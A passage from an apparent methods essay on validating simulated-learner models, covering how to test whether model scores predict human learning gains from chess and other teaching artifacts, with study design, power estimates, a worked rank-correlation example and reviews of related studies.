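| 27 broad skills | 0.69 | 55.7 | 41% |
| 90 narrow skills | 0.74 | 88.1 | 36% |

AUC favours the narrow skills, but they require more work for no better result. These figures come from replaying old records in which nobody followed either rule, so they don't measure what the rules would have caused. In simulations with known answers, the new measures tracked true effort and outcome almost perfectly, while AUC was only weakly related to either. The simulated students followed the Bayesian model, though, so real students would be a harder test. *A Framework for Multifaceted Evaluation of Student Models* (Huang, González-Brenes and colleagues, 2015) recommends judging a model's plausibility and consistency as well as its predictions.

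How accurate a model appears can also depend on which model chose the test questions. In *Exploring the Role of Small Differences in Predictive Accuracy using Simulated Data*, Nižnan, Papoušek and Pelánek simulated 5,000 students and had several models each choose 50 questions per student from a pool of 200. When a perfect model chose the questions, all the models had similar prediction errors, and even a model that always made the same prediction looked competitive. This is because a good model picks questions whose outcomes are uncertain, which are hard for any model to predict.

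In the same study, a model with some questions assigned to the wrong topic performed almost as well as the corrected version when it had chosen the questions itself, but it did worse on data collected by other models. Anyone validating a learner model should therefore test it on more than the artifacts it selected.

### The decisive study

The most direct test of a learner model is whether its scores predict how much people learn from different artifacts. Researchers would first finalize the model and record its score for every artifact. They would then draw perhaps 20 artifacts at random from those the model accepts and 20 from those it rejects. The study of AlphaZero's concepts had no rejected group.

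Including rejected artifacts makes the test more informative. If scores and human gains have a correlation of 0.6 across all artifacts, and both are normally distributed, the correlation within the top-scoring half is only about 0.4. A study of only accepted artifacts could therefore make a good model look mediocre, and it could not reveal good lessons that were rejected because of low scores.

The researchers would recruit people who fit the reference observer, such as chess players rated 1400 to 1600, and randomly assign each person to one artifact. A control group would spend the same time on unrelated material. Everyone would take a test before studying and another afterwards, with new tasks and no outside help. A third test a month later would measure retention. Each of the last two tests should include some tasks that use the same idea in an unfamiliar setting, to measure transfer.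 The analysis should still include people who quit.

Each artifact's learning gain is its group's average improvement minus the control group's. The main result is the correlation between these gains and the model's scores, calculated separately for immediate learning, retention and transfer. A model that ranks artifacts well for immediate learning may rank them badly for retention and transfer, especially if it doesn't simulate forgetting. The researchers should also check whether the model predicts the gains better than a simpler method, such as a teacher's rating.

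Human inconsistency limits this correlation just as it limits move-matching accuracy. Suppose the artifacts' true gains have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the gains of individuals studying the same artifact have a standard deviation of 15. With 20 people per artifact, real differences between artifacts account for 69% of the variance in measured gains, so even a perfect learner model would reach a correlation of only about 0.83.

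This design needs 800 people plus the control group. If the measured correlation were 0.5, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.7. Adding artifacts would narrow that range more than adding people to each group. A second round should test artifacts that a generator has optimized to score well on the learner model, because a model that predicts human learning well on ordinary artifacts may still overrate optimized ones.

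### Five artifacts and two models

An invented example shows how a model that predicts human moves more accurately can rank ideas less accurately. Model A matches 57% of human moves and scores each idea by how much more often 1700-rated players find the right moves than 1500-rated players do. Model B, a simulated learner, matches only 45% of moves, but it learns from the examples and predicts the gain. Players rated 1500 then study each idea for an hour. Ranks are in brackets.

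| Idea | Human gain, in points | Model A's score | Model B's predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method in a rook endgame | 24 (1) | 0.00 (5) | 20 (2) |
| Two-move fork | 15 (2) | 0.25 (2) | 26 (1) |
| Long calculation in sharp positions | 9 (3) | 0.30 (1) | 5 (4) |
| Quiet sacrifice | 4 (4) | 0.05 (3) | 8 (3) |
| Routine recapture | 1 (5) | 0.03 (4) | 2 (5) |

With $n$ artifacts, and $d$ standing for the difference between an artifact's two ranks, the rank correlation is

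$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

For model A, the squared differences are 16, 0, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 22, so $\rho = 1 - 132/120 = -0.10$. For model B, they add up to 4, so $\rho = 0.80$.

Model A ranks the rook method last because nobody uses it yet, and long calculation first because stronger players are much better at it, regardless of how long they took to improve. It could give both scores even if it predicted perfectly what people do now. Model B scores the fork too high and long calculation too low, but its ranking is roughly right.

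Five artifacts are enough to show the arithmetic but too few to choose between real models, because a random ranking of five would reach a correlation of 0.80 or higher about one time in 15.

### Studies that come close

*VizQStudio* (2026) tested how well people learned from material designed with the help of simulated students. The system shows instructors how 50 simulated learners might reason about a multiple-choice question on reading charts, so that the instructors can revise the question. In an online study, people learned from either ten questions designed with the system or a comparison set. Among the 79 people with matched tests before and after, both groups improved significantly and ended at similar levels. If the groups were about equal in size, the study could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations, so it could have missed a modest benefit from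 the simulated students. The study compared two sets of questions and did not check whether a score for each question predicted learning.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, came closer to the decisive study. They asked which explanations of a machine-learning model would help people with a task, such as predicting the model's output or detecting faulty training data. For each type of explanation, they trained a separate agent on the information a participant would see, then measured its accuracy on new cases. They compared the agents' results with those of earlier human studies and a new one of their own. When the agents' accuracy differed significantly between two explanations, people's accuracy also did, in a similar way.

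Chen and colleagues included explanations that did not help the agents in their comparison, so it could test the agents' negative results as well as their positive ones. They intend the agents for screening before a human study, and warn that small differences between agents may not carry over to people.

The agents received explanations during training and with each test case, so their accuracy measures how much useful information an explanation contains, which may differ from what a person retains after reading it. To test learnability, the researchers would have to remove the explanations before the final test and repeat that test weeks later.
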